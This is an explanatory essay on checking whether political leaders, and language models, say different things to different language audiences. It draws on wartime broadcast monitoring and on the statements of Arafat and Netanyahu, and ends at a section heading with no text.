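# Checking whether leaders, and language models, say different things in different languages

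## How one speaker can tell two audiences different things, and how the difference is checked

Political leaders often address their own citizens in one language and foreigners in another. The two versions may agree, differ in tone, omit different things or directly contradict each other, and most listeners understand only one of them. Governments, campaign groups, journalists and scholars have compared such versions for decades, and critics have accused some of those making the comparisons of translating badly or choosing passages unfairly. Researchers now make a similar comparison with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by asking a model the same question in several languages.

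The home-language version is what a leader or government says in the language of its own public. The foreign-language version is what the same leader or government says to people abroad, or publishes for them as a translation. An official translation is one that the speaker's own government or party issues.

### Why language separates audiences

Speeches in Arabic or Chinese are easy to find online, but only people who know the language can judge them. *Europeans and their languages* (European Commission, 2024) reports that 47% of people in the European Union say they can hold a conversation in English as a foreign language, 11% in French and 10% in German. These figures probably overstate how many people could check a speech, because holding a conversation is easier than noticing that a sentence is missing from a policy speech. Machine translation could help some of the others check, but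 about 60% of respondents rarely or never use it.

One audience may also be better able to check than the other. Among Israeli Jews, 2.4% can read a short Arabic text and 0.4% can read a book, according to Van Leer Jerusalem Institute figures in The Jerusalem Post's *Educators urge comprehensive roll-out of Arabic studies for co-existence*. Among Arab citizens of Israel, 92% have some command of Hebrew, according to an opinion article, Ynet's *Israeli Jews must learn Arabic for the sake of society*. Most Arab citizens can therefore follow at least part of a Hebrew speech unaided, while nearly all Jewish Israelis need an intermediary for an Arabic one.

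Foreign readers see only the remarks that somebody picked out and translated, and they cannot check the wording or see the rest of the speech. Often they do not even know that a translator was involved. *‘The Prime Minister said ...’* (Schäffner, 2008) points out that newspapers regularly quote foreign politicians without mentioning the translator, and other politicians then react to the translated words. Writers who think the language barrier has gone therefore seem only half right. A reporter for the Jewish news agency JTA argued that a provocative remark in a leader's native language will now appear in English within minutes, and Diplomatic Diary's *How to Communicate Official Policy to a Globalized World* (2022) makes the related argument that home and foreign audiences have merged into one.

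Does a speaker gain from keeping the audiences apart? The economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked this out for a very simple case. A speaker knows which of two situations is the true one and two audiences do not. Each audience then picks one of two actions, and wants the action that suits the truth. Talk costs nothing and nobody can verify it. Let $v_1$ be what the speaker gains in situation 1 if the first audience believes the truth and not the opposite (a negative number means the truth hurts), and $v_2$ the same for situation 2. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the matching gains with the second audience. In private, the first audience can rely on the speaker only if neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ is negative, because otherwise the speaker would lie in one of the situations. In public both audiences hear the same claim, so the gains add up, and honest talk requires

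$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

Suppose a politician wants hawks to see a hawk and doves to see a dove. In this invented example, if the politician really is a hawk, telling the truth is worth 3 with the hawks and −1 with the doves. If the politician is a dove, the values swap. Neither group can trust a private assurance, because the politician would sometimes gain by lying to that group. In public, both groups hear the same claim, so the truth is worth a total of 2 in either case and the claim becomes believable. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

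A second audience can also keep a speaker from being frank. Suppose a leader in peace talks gains 1 from being frank with foreign negotiators in either situation, but loses 3 if the home public learns of a readiness to compromise. A leader who is ready to compromise would then be frank in private but not in public, where frankness would bring a net loss of 2. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of treaty negotiations, where full publicity might leave only "vacuous posturing".

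A speaker can use a foreign language to address one audience more or less privately, until someone translates the speech for the other. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, being heard by both audiences can make the speaker more honest or less honest, depending on the stakes. The model leaves out reputation, which gives a leader who expects to be quoted again next year a further reason to keep the versions consistent.

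### Four kinds of difference

When two versions do not match, the mismatch may be of several kinds, and they deserve very different reactions. The examples here are invented.

- A change of tone keeps the content and alters its force: a minister promises at home to "crush" smugglers and promises abroad to take "firm action" against them.
- An omission leaves out of one version something the other contains: both versions offer talks, but only the one for home adds that the troops will stay.
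- A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, or that the speaker cannot both mean: the island "will be ours forever" at home, and its status is "open to negotiation" abroad.
- An apparent difference comes from the translation alone: a president uses a home-language idiom for "we are patient", and a foreign newspaper prints "we are sharpening our knives slowly".

The categories are harder to separate in practice. Sabine Mokry, a political scientist, compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official English translations. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, published by China Focus, she sorts the differences by severity into minor differences, which leave the meaning unchanged, differences in degree, and substantive differences, which change the meaning. In one substantive case, the Chinese text places the United Nations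 at the core of the "current" global governance system, and the official English drops "current". The omission is only one word, but that word suggests that the system might not last.

Apparent differences are common because registers and connotations vary between languages. Chinese officials used to describe their own publicity work in English as "propaganda", a literal translation of *xuanchuan*. The word has a bad connotation in English that the government did not want, as Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* notes. Translators can also make a speaker sound better. A columnist who read Donald Trump's tweets in Russian for The Moscow Times' *Meester Trump Tweets in Russian* found that the translators cut his repetitions, tidied his unfinished thoughts and made him sound more presidential. But plain speech that is acceptable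 from a politician in English can come across as deliberately rude in another language, as the translation scholar David Bellos said in The Takeaway's *For Translators, A Tricky President* (2017).

### The steps of a comparison

A sound comparison has six steps, and a press conference of 16 August 2011 shows why most of them matter. The French president Nicolas Sarkozy and the German chancellor Angela Merkel presented joint proposals for the eurozone in Paris, he in French and she in German. Each government posted a transcript in its own language on its website. Schäffner (2012), in *Unknown agents in translated political discourse*, compared the two transcripts.

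The checker starts by getting both originals, because without them a checker can mistake an interpreter's or editor's choice of words for the politician's. In the French transcript, Sarkozy calls for a *gouvernement économique*, an economic government, for the eurozone. In the German transcript, he first proposes *wirtschaftspolitische Steuerung*, roughly the steering of economic policy, and a sentence later an economic government. According to a note on the German website, the German text of his remarks comes from the simultaneous interpreting. Someone who read only that text might wrongly think that Sarkozy had wavered.

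Debates can go wrong when critics blame a text's drafters for the wording of a translation. Ayyad (2011), in *Translation and Peace*, studied 31 Arabic, English and Hebrew versions of five Israeli-Palestinian peace plans, including the Geneva Accord, which its negotiators drafted in English. Two Israeli academics and a Palestinian politician, all judging translations, accused the drafters of misleading the public. One of them called the Arabic text a "clear fraud".

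The next step is to match the versions by event and date. If a checker pairs a speech from January with an interview from June, an ordinary change of policy will look like duplicity. Even correctly matched versions can differ for innocent reasons. A JTA reporter compared two messages that Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, recorded for the same Independence Day. The Hebrew one dwelt on barbecues, a border fence and the cost of living, and the English one on Israel as a unique liberal democracy with millions of friends. The reporter reasonably saw nothing wrong with that. The messages were written separately, and a topic missing from one of them is much weaker evidence of duplicity than a sentence that a government cut from a translation of the same text.

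Then someone translates the home-language version afresh, without relying on the official translation, so that the check doesn't inherit any softening or errors from it. Translation software helps with this step. Mokry ran her Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the output with the official English. Both programs exposed every difference in degree that she had found by hand. Google Translate exposed 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4%. The one that both missed was a phrase that describes China as a great power in the Chinese text but only as a country in the English. Because Mokry already knew where the differences were, her test measured how many the programs missed, but not how often they would suggest a difference that wasn't there. Idioms are a likely source of such false alarms. The China researcher Bell suggests in *‘Translators and traitors’*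 that a vivid physical image that seems out of place in a diplomatic statement may be a word-for-word translation of an idiom.

It makes sense to classify the difference as one of tone, omission, contradiction or translation only at this point. People who skip this step tend to describe every difference as "says one thing at home and another abroad", and so give a warmer adjective the same weight as a reversed promise.

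The fifth step is to look for other statements on the same point, since any single sentence may be a slip. For the eurozone proposals, Schäffner found that a Franco-German declaration of October 2010 already had "economic government" in French, "economic governance" in English and a phrase about economic *cooperation* in German. German politicians had repeatedly argued that the eurozone needed agreed rules and supervision, not a new government. The mild wording in the German transcript therefore fits a pattern ten months old, although nobody outside the process can say whether the interpreter or an editor was following it.

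Last, the checker asks the speaker, which is the easiest way to learn of a misheard word or a later correction. A journalist in effect did this the day before the Paris meeting, asking the German government's spokesman, Steffen Seibert, whether *Steuerung* ruled out a common financial policy. Seibert replied that the phrase was an attempt to put the vague word "governance" into reasonable German. Speakers have an interest in how their words are understood, though. Seibert's explanation may well be true, but the phrase was also politically convenient.

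### Who does the checking, and what it can establish

State services such as BBC Monitoring and the former US Foreign Broadcast Information Service have translated foreign media for officials. Advocacy groups publish translations to support a cause, and critics count the translation organisation MEMRI among these groups. Reporters compare versions when a story depends on the wording. Embassies follow the local press for their own governments and complain when it misquotes their leaders. Scholars are the most likely to work through a whole set of documents, as Mokry did. Specialist bodies translate and annotate texts that exist only in Chinese, as the Center for Strategic Translation does in *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century*.

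Disputes about this work usually mix up three separate questions: whether the translation is right, whether the choice of statements is fair, and whether the difference reveals what the speaker intends.

The accuracy of a translation is the easiest question to settle. A translation that changes the original's meaning is a mistranslation, and people who know both languages can check for this by comparing the two texts. They will agree on most sentences, though perhaps not on every idiom.

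It is harder to check whether statements were chosen fairly, because every quotation can be accurate and the overall picture still false. Selective translation is accurate translation of an unrepresentative choice of statements. The blog post *What did Angela Merkel really say?* on Language on the Move gives a small example. The English newspaper reports that the blogger had read about a Merkel speech left out her statement that Islam was now part of Germany, which the blogger thought was the most remarkable thing in it. To judge a selection, one needs the denominator, which is the full set of statements it was taken from. Ten belligerent quotations from one year are more representative of a leader who gave twelve speeches that year than of one who gave four hundred. Governments also select by deciding which languages to publish in. The League of Arab States translated its peace initiative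 into English but not Hebrew, which Ayyad links to the fact that only two of its members had peace treaties with Israel.

Comparisons most often overreach when they infer intention. Leaders most need to impress their own public, so the home-language version may be the less sincere one, although many people assume the opposite because leaders answer to that public. Bell argues that the English versions from China's foreign ministry do less to manage the leadership's image at home, and so may sometimes come closer to the substance of what its diplomats conveyed. In Farrell and Gibbons' model, too, whether an audience hears the truth depends on the speaker's stakes with it, so the home audience is not guaranteed to be the one that hears it.

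Observers also interpret the same gaps differently. Robert Lighthizer, a former US trade representative, accused Beijing of "watering down" harsh language in English, while Mokry, in MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, stresses that the translations preserved the core policy aims. Comparing the two texts will rarely show which interpretation is right. Budgets, orders, votes and later conduct are better evidence of what a government means to do.

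### The same check on a language model

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions. Developers first train it to predict how a passage continues, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Because the text comes in many languages, one model can usually converse in many. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the text differs between languages in volume, framing and political vocabulary, and that the later training differs too. They also note that language splits a provider's users into groups who cannot see one another's answers, which puts them in the same position as a leader's two audiences.

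A cross-language audit puts the same questions to a model in several languages and compares the answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical audit. For the dispute between Turkey and Greece over islands in the Aegean, the researchers machine-translated each question into Turkish and Greek, translated the answers into English, and had a language model identify the stance in each.

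Parts of the check are easier with a language model, because the tester has both originals, can match them exactly, and decides how many answers to collect. But translation is a bigger concern because it happens twice, and a poorly chosen word in the Greek question can produce a difference that looks political. Audits have found everything from near-complete agreement to wide variation. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models gave the same answer in four Swiss languages on between 50.0% and 97.9% of votes.

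Asking the speaker to respond has no good equivalent for language models. A model will readily explain why its Greek answer differed from its Turkish one, but there is little reason to think the explanation gives the actual cause. Testers can instead repeat the same question in the same language to measure how much the answers vary between runs. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this four times for every model and language. They draw no conclusion about intent from the remaining differences between languages, since they could not observe the providers' training data or how much effort each company had put into each language.

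## Government services that compared home and foreign broadcasts

Radio gave governments their first chance to make such comparisons every day. By the late 1930s, a state broadcaster could address its own public on one wavelength and foreigners, in their own languages, on several others. Anyone with a good receiver could pick up both, and Britain and the United States each set up an organisation to monitor these broadcasts.

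### From the receiver to the report

The BBC set up its monitoring service, now called BBC Monitoring, in 1939 at Wood Norton, a country house near Evesham in the English Midlands. The British government paid for the work. The early monitors, many of them refugees from Germany and Austria, listened to foreign stations, translated what seemed important and issued it in a Daily Digest.

The American service began because Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, feared that war would close embassies and cut off their reporting, according to the CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis*. He turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated domestic radio, and on 26 February 1941 the FCC received money for a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service. After some name changes, it became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, known to most users of its reports as FBIS.

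Monitors recorded broadcasts, then transcribed and translated selected parts, and editors compiled the translations into a daily report for officials. Analysts compared the new material with what the same station had broadcast before. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of this work, reports that by the early 1950s the translators were so fast that analysts sometimes had the opening of a Soviet broadcast before the transmission ended.

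Material could be lost at each of these stages. If a monitor summarised the home bulletin but transcribed the foreign one in full, an analyst in Washington might think the home bulletin had left out something that listeners in Berlin or Moscow had actually heard. Careful analysts therefore checked the recording before treating a missing sentence as significant.

FBIS issued its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. According to a CIA article on the service's history, the report warned of an "increasingly belligerent tone" from Tokyo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had noticed a real change, but their warning about tone did not indicate where or when an attack would come.

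### Reasoning backward from a broadcast

At first, nobody knew how to turn translations into intelligence. Harold Graves, who came from a radio monitoring project at Princeton to organise the American service, recalled that he had no idea how to begin until someone told him that scientific analysts should classify and count. His staff tried this but soon found they could spot patterns without counting. They also abandoned an elaborate coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped to design. This account comes from the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a declassified memo that an FBIS analyst based on two years of interviews and archival work.

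Hans Speier, who headed the German section, set a rule that lasted longer. Analysts had to sort statements by how much authority they carried, so that a minister's speech did not count the same as an unsigned late-night commentary.

Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, later described the analysts' reasoning as a chain. Leaders face a situation, estimate how it will develop and decide on a policy. The policy gives their propagandists a goal, and they choose a technique to achieve it and write the words that go on air. Analysts hear only the words, so they have to infer each earlier step from the one after it, and more than one explanation may fit at each step.

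Graves explained the idea to Congress in 1944 by describing a small boy who has been in a fight. When asked who won, the boy says the other one didn't fight fair, and his parents know at once that he lost. Graves suggested that a burst of atrocity stories on German radio might likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany. The CIA memo expresses doubt that this would have persuaded the congressmen. They could interpret the boy's answer because they knew how small boys talk, but Graves would have had to show them how German radio had behaved after earlier defeats.

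Comparing home and foreign broadcasts helps an analyst infer a government's policy from its propaganda goals. One policy can require different messages for different audiences, so the analyst looks for a policy that would explain both sets of broadcasts. Suppose a government threatens its neighbour in the neighbour's language while its home stations keep reporting on harvests and football. It may only want to frighten the neighbour. If the home stations also start talking about sacrifice and rationing, it becomes more plausible that the government is planning for war, because it would gain little from alarming its own people over a bluff.

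This is close to Farrell and Gibbons's point that a speaker's honesty depends on what is at stake with each audience, but wartime analysts had to guess the stakes. They could do this only because the regime controlled its media tightly enough for the broadcasts to serve its policy.

### The promise of retaliation

The most admired inference in George's book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) came from British analysts. In 1943, as Allied bombers were destroying German cities, German propaganda promised the German public retaliation. British officials needed to know whether the promise was based on a new weapon.

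The analysts concentrated on what Germans were hearing, because a threat aimed only at British listeners could frighten them whether or not the weapon existed. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, because the public would eventually find out. On that assumption, Germany did have some sort of new weapon.

The analysts then tried to work out the date. They reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would be careful not to promise retaliation more than three months before he could deliver it. They could then use subtle shifts in the promises to estimate when the German leaders expected to strike. The CIA's review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George* calls this work brilliant and adds that the American analysts did less well on the same problem.

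The first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in June 1944, so the analysts were right about the weapon. Their dating is harder to judge because they were estimating what German leaders expected in 1943. Those leaders could not foresee every delay, so the estimate could be correct even if the weapon came later than the estimated date.

A thesis by Kirwin on Nazi propaganda inside Germany partly supports the assumption about the home audience. After the German defeat at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, Germans increasingly noticed the gap between propaganda and the real war, and many turned to rumours and other unofficial sources. A minister who was losing credibility had good reason to avoid an empty promise, but also good reason to promise anything that might keep people going. The rule was probably based largely on the years from 1939 to 1942, when Germany was mostly winning and its propagandists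 had less need to lie. It held in this case, but it was less reliable in 1943 than its past success would have suggested.

### How often the analysts were right

George also checked the American analysts' work on Germany more systematically. He reconstructed their reasoning, compared their inferences with captured German documents, and found that 81% of the inferences were accurate. His 20 case studies cover questions such as whether Germany would attack in Russia in 1943 and what its leaders expected in 1942 about an Allied second front.

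The German documents provided a better test of the analysts' method than most methods of political analysis have faced. The analysts had written down their conclusions during the war, so they could not adjust them afterwards, and the documents were never meant for Allied readers.

The 81% covers only the inferences George could score. To score a claim about what Nazi leaders privately expected, he needed a document recording those expectations. Much of the evidence came from Goebbels's diary. Doob's *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* describes the surviving manuscript as running from January 1942 to December 1943, with many gaps. If George could score only half of the inferences, the accuracy of the full set could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 81% does not establish the success rate of the whole method.

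The percentage also counts easy and hard inferences equally. A well-informed newspaper reader might have got many of the inferences right without any monitoring, and George would have needed that reader's score to show how much the broadcasts added. He was also not a neutral examiner, because he was judging his own former section, though knowing how the analysts had worked helped him reconstruct their reasoning.

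George also discussed cases where the analysis failed. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, nobody had briefed the American analysts to look for signs of German concern about the region, and they kept looking for clues about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. George accepted that a government planning a surprise might skip the usual propaganda preparation, leaving analysts nothing to find.

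### Soviet newscasts and Chinese warnings

Budget cuts had almost ended the American analysis by the mid-1940s. It revived in 1947 with communist media as its main subject. George's early research on the wartime inferences was circulating inside the CIA by October 1949.

In the early 1950s FBIS reported regularly on signs of imminent hostilities in Soviet domestic newscasts. Soviet leaders could threaten or reassure foreign audiences as diplomacy required, but if they expected war they would eventually have to prepare their own population. The analysts were thus using domestic broadcasts to check those aimed abroad, much as the British had done in 1943.

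In October 1950, China sent troops into North Korea and called them volunteers. On 1 November, Terrazas writes, FBIS analysts inferred from a very unusual Chinese propaganda campaign alone that the force numbered at least 100,000 and possibly many times more. This was much closer to the truth than the estimate of about 18,000 from other American intelligence organisations. A campaign on that scale made little sense if China had sent only a token force. But the main clue was how far the campaign departed from China's normal output, which analysts could have noticed without comparing home and foreign versions.

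Two later Chinese cases in the CIA memo depend on the same kind of comparison with the past. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about an American aircraft in Chinese airspace. The wording was fierce, but China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect no retaliation this time. In December 1978 the files showed that China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats it had not used since its 1962 war with India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. The second inference was riskier than it looks because it rested on a single precedent. An FBIS analyst arguing for more work of this kind also had good reason to choose cases that turned out well.

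Colleagues in the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence, which wrote the agency's daily assessments, were less impressed. The office thought propaganda analysts should only describe the nature and direction of propaganda, and it called conclusions that went further "dangerous" and "hazardous". FBIS itself put a warning on its reports, telling readers to test any inference drawn only from propaganda against other evidence. This advice seems about right. The Korean estimate was valuable because it contradicted the other sources and gave officials a reason to look again, but planning a campaign on it alone would have been reckless.

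### When the schedule explains the difference

A home service and a foreign service usually have different editors, different amounts of airtime and audiences with different interests. Their broadcasts will therefore differ every day, even if the government does not want to deceive anyone.

Take an invented example. A home news programme carries 24 items, and the same state's foreign-language bulletin has room for eight of them. If the foreign editors chose at random, any given item would be missing two times out of three. Now suppose the government wants to hide one item from foreigners, and that such an order works 95% of the time. The omission favours the theory of concealment by only

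$$\frac{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{concealment})}{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{routine})} = \frac{0.95}{0.67} \approx 1.4.$$

An analyst who starts with odds of 10 to 1 against concealment should still put them at about 7 to 1 against after noticing the gap.

If the item led the home news for ten days and never appeared abroad, the case would look much stronger, because ten independent random choices would all leave it out less than 2% of the time. But editors do not choose at random, and a foreign desk that considers grain quotas dull will leave them out every day for years, so the ten omissions would reflect a single decision. The analyst needs to know how the desk has treated similar items before, which is why FBIS kept files of leaders' statements going back decades.

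Scheduling is a less likely explanation for some differences. An analyst can learn more from a cut inside a leader's speech than from a missing news story, especially if the foreign service broadcast the sentences on either side of the cut. A change that appears in several foreign languages on the same day probably came from someone above the individual language desks. Speier's rule about authority is also useful here, since junior editors have more freedom to change a commentary than a head of state's words.

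The problem grows as governments loosen their control. In the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost* (openness) let more opinions into the Soviet media, so an unusual article no longer necessarily meant a change of policy or a quarrel among the leaders. The 1988 memo proposed studying the "gatekeepers", the people who decide what a medium carries, and working out their new rules before drawing any conclusions. This was the right place to start, although it meant admitting that the old inferences had depended on a degree of central control that was disappearing.

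### From wartime listening posts to closed databases

FBIS nearly disappeared more than once. Congress investigated it in 1943 as part of a hostile review of the FCC, and most of its analysis then moved to the Office of War Information, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Foreign Broadcast Information Service*. In December 1945 the FCC announced it would close the service, but the War Department took it over and in 1946 passed it to the body that became the CIA a year later. FBIS then slowly expanded to nearly 20 listening posts. It also worked with the BBC, for instance to cover the Baltic states and the north-western Soviet Union.

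In 2005 the US government turned FBIS into the Open Source Center, which also covered websites and other public material. The CIA reorganised it as the Open Source Enterprise in 2015. For decades people outside government could read many of the translations, first in printed daily reports that research libraries collected and later through a subscription database called World News Connection. The government closed that database at the end of 2013, so scholars and journalists lost access to new translations, though officials kept theirs.

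BBC Monitoring has stayed more open, selling subscriptions to media organisations, companies and universities as well as serving the British government. Since 2013 the television licence fee has paid for most of it, replacing direct government funding. In 2018 it moved to London from Caversham Park, the mansion near Reading where it had worked since 1943.

Machine translation has made up for part of what outsiders lost, since anyone can now get a rough English version of a speech within seconds. It helps less with radio bulletins, which someone has to record when they air, or with learning how a station usually covers a subject. Researchers with the old daily reports could at least look up what else a leader had said that month. People without a subscription now depend more on the clips and translations that others, including privately funded groups such as MEMRI, choose to publish.

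## Arafat and Netanyahu: two leaders accused of saying one thing at home and another in English

People who accuse a leader of saying one thing at home and another abroad usually offer two or three striking quotations, which can't show how typical those statements are. Yasser Arafat faced the accusation for years. He led the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and, from 1994, the Palestinian Authority, which ran parts of Gaza and the West Bank under the Oslo peace accords with Israel. In his case, two critics did a count rather than rely on a few quotations. Benjamin Netanyahu, who has led Israel for most of the time since 2009, makes the same complaint about Palestinian leaders, and other Israelis make it about him. He was still prime minister in early December 2026, when a rival was trying to form a government (Lubell, 2026, *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu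 era*).

### Counting what Arafat said

Arafat made two main promises when he shook hands with Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in September 1993. He would publicly call on Palestinians to reject violence and terrorism, and he would seek coexistence with Israel. In the Middle East Forum's *Two-Faced Yasir*, Daniel Pipes, a historian, and Alexander Stillman checked whether he had kept those promises. The printed version, dated 25 September 1995, is online as the Washington Examiner's *TWO-FACED YASIR* (1995). It probably first ran in The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine whose old articles the Examiner hosts.

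Pipes and Stillman collected 244 of Arafat's speeches, press conferences and interviews from July 1994, when he took control in Gaza and Jericho, to June 1995. They sorted each statement by its main audience rather than by the language Arafat was speaking, although the two will usually have matched. They judged the audience of a speech by where he gave it, of a press conference by which reporters attended (almost always Western ones), and of an interview by the language of the journalist's outlet. This gave 126 statements to Westerners (including Israelis) and 118 to Muslims.

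Violence against Israelis was relevant in 51 of the statements, 38 to Westerners and 13 to Muslims. Arafat condemned it in just over half of the statements to Westerners and in none of those to Muslims. After a suicide bombing at Netzarim, an Israeli settlement in Gaza, in November 1994, he told an Israeli journalist that he totally rejected such acts and that his forces had arrested 136 members of the militant group Islamic Jihad. He didn't mention the attack in any of the nine statements he made to Arab audiences in the following week. When an Arabic newspaper in London asked him whether attacks by Hamas, the largest Palestinian Islamist group, were legitimate jihad, he asked why the militants didn't operate from Syria and Jordan instead. At an Islamic summit that December, he called for jihad to continue until there was a Palestinian state with Jerusalem as its capital.

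The results on Israel's permanence are much weaker. Only about 20 statements were relevant, and the authors do not say how many were made to each audience. They report that Arafat spoke warmly of coexistence to Westerners, but spoke to Arabs of honouring an agreement because the Palestinians had signed it. They also acknowledge that he never denied Israel's permanence to an Arab audience, so on this promise he changed his tone and left things out but did not contradict himself.

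### How much weight the numbers can bear

Could the split on violence be luck? Take "just over half" of 38 to mean 20. There were then 20 condemnations among the 51 statements and 31 statements without one. If the audience made no difference, the first of the 13 statements to Muslims would have a 31 in 51 chance of containing no condemnation, the second a 30 in 50 chance, and so on. The chance that all 13 contain none is

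$$\frac{31}{51}\times\frac{30}{50}\times\frac{29}{49}\times\cdots\times\frac{19}{39} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about 4 in 10,000.

That calculation treats the 51 statements as independent. But Arafat presumably talked about violence mostly after attacks, so several statements may reflect a single decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 38 statements came from ten separate decisions, five of them to condemn, and the 13 from only three. Chance alone would then produce a split this lopsided about 20% of the time.

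Readers can't work out the real figure from the published text, but the text gives some reason for concern. Pipes and Stillman describe the 13 as occasions when Arafat mentioned terrorist violence. They also say he sometimes avoided the subject by staying silent, and cite the nine statements after Netzarim as an example. If those nine are among the 13, most of the Muslim group comes from a single week. If they are not, Pipes and Stillman are explaining the count with evidence from outside it.

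With so few statements, the count is also better evidence that Arafat rarely condemned violence when speaking to Muslims than that he never did. If he had condemned it in one out of every five relevant statements to them, 13 such statements in a row would still contain no condemnation about 5% of the time.

The two groups of statements also differ in format. Reporters at a press conference ask about the latest bombing, while nobody asks questions at an Islamic summit. This may explain why the subject came up in 30% of Arafat's statements to Westerners and only 11% of those to Muslims. It explains less well why he never condemned the violence when the subject did come up with Muslims, since he avoided the question even when an Arabic-language journalist asked him directly in the London interview. A fairer comparison would use only his answers to direct questions.

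In the text they submitted, Pipes and Stillman do not say who decided what counted as a condemnation, whether that person knew the audience while deciding, or whether a second reader agreed. They also do not say where their transcripts and translations came from. If they used a service that translated only newsworthy speeches, the 244 statements were already a selection. Some coding decisions must have been hard. They explain *jihad* as "righteous war", but the word can also mean a struggle without weapons. One of their examples of the message to Arabs comes from a press conference, a format they say was almost always aimed at Western audiences. It may be an exception, but readers cannot check without a list of the statements.

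Pipes and Stillman's politics make these gaps more serious. Pipes was not a neutral reader of Arafat. He founded the Middle East Forum in 1994, led it until 2025 and published a book called *Israel Victory* in 2024. Even a mixed assessment of his work, History News Network's *Daniel Pipes*, praises his tenacity in confronting militant Islam. Still, he and Stillman reported how many statements they examined, which most of Arafat's accusers did not, and they included the finding about Israel's permanence even though it didn't fit their title. Two coders who did not know the audience for each statement could repeat the exercise, and the difference on violence is large enough that some of it would probably remain.

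### Netanyahu in Hebrew and in English

The evidence about Netanyahu, by contrast, consists of episodes spread over more than ten years, which reporters and opponents noticed because they looked bad. There is no count of all the statements these episodes were drawn from, so nobody can use them to rank him against Arafat.

Shortly before the Israeli election of March 2015, the news site NRG interviewed Netanyahu in Hebrew and asked whether he still accepted the idea of a Palestinian state, as he had in a 2009 speech. He answered that anyone who meant to create a Palestinian state "today" would be giving radical Islam a launching ground against Israel. The interviewer then asked whether this meant no such state would be created if he were prime minister, and he said, "Indeed." After winning the election, he told American television in English that he wanted "a sustainable, peaceful two-state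 solution" and had not changed his policy.

Netanyahu's defenders blamed the press. The Washington Examiner's *Lost in translation?* (2015) points out that many news outlets left out the word "today", which turned a judgement about timing into a permanent refusal. It also cites David Horovitz, the editor of The Times of Israel, who thought it reasonable to say that such a narrow country should not give up territory while the region was in turmoil. Netanyahu's position was not new. In *Netanyahu finally speaks his mind*, Horovitz had complained that few outlets reported an earlier press conference at which the prime minister ruled out full Palestinian sovereignty.

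The point about "today" is fair, but Netanyahu's second answer did not contain the word, and the only limit it set was his own time in office. A politician does not contradict himself by promising voters that no Palestinian state will arise while he governs and telling Americans that he would like one eventually. But Netanyahu's Israeli voters and American viewers were likely to expect opposite things of his next term, and his vagueness helped him with both groups.

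In November 2015 the order of languages was reversed, with English first. On 10 November, at the Center for American Progress in Washington, the scholar David Makovsky asked Netanyahu about acting alone to settle Israel's borders with the Palestinian territories. "Unilateralism, I suppose that is possible," Netanyahu replied in English, adding that it would have to meet Israel's security criteria and would need broader international understanding than existed at the time. Makovsky thought Netanyahu had shown he was open to the idea. The next day Naftali Bennett, the education minister and a coalition partner, said that giving up land unilaterally was always a grave mistake.

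Later that day a spokesman for Likud, Netanyahu's party, issued a statement in Hebrew. He denied that Netanyahu had been talking about withdrawal, said Netanyahu had meant steps to strengthen Israel against terrorism, and promised that Netanyahu would not uproot settlements. The statement also appeared on Netanyahu's Facebook page and Twitter account. According to Jewish Journal's *In Hebrew, Netanyahu retracts comments on unilateral withdrawal* (2015), English versions of such statements usually went out at the same time, but this one had none.

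This is the best-documented of the episodes, because the omission can be compared with the usual practice. An English-speaking reader who relied on Netanyahu's channels would have seen the hint and missed the retraction. In his defence, the hint was faint, he had never mentioned settlements, and The Jerusalem Post soon translated the Hebrew. Someone in his office may have been in a hurry to calm Bennett. But the statement was about a remark made in English to Americans, so they were an obvious audience for the correction.

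An interpreter was largely responsible for an apparent scandal in January 2024. On the 18th, three months into the war in Gaza, Netanyahu gave a televised address in Hebrew. The English narrator on the Israeli channel i24NEWS said that Israel must "control the entire area from the river to the sea". The words echoed a Palestinian slogan that some groups consider antisemitic, and the clip spread quickly. The Associated Press, The Guardian and Al Jazeera instead quoted him as demanding "security control over the entire territory west of the Jordan River". i24NEWS deleted its post, but other outlets had already copied it. A writer for The Jewish Press, an American Orthodox newspaper, objected that Netanyahu had not used the slogan, though the writer made clear that he would have welcomed it.

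Snopes, a fact-checking site, concluded that the wording was in dispute but the meaning was not, since both versions cover all the Palestinian territories. Snopes is right about the territory, but the i24NEWS version also dropped the word "security", which matters more than the change to the slogan. A state can keep military control over a territory while somebody else runs its schools and courts, but "control" on its own suggests that Israel would run those too. Still, neither version leaves room for a fully sovereign Palestinian state. Netanyahu added that he tells his American friends the same thing, and a White House spokesman agreed that the comment was not new.

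### One night, two accounts of the Gaza plan

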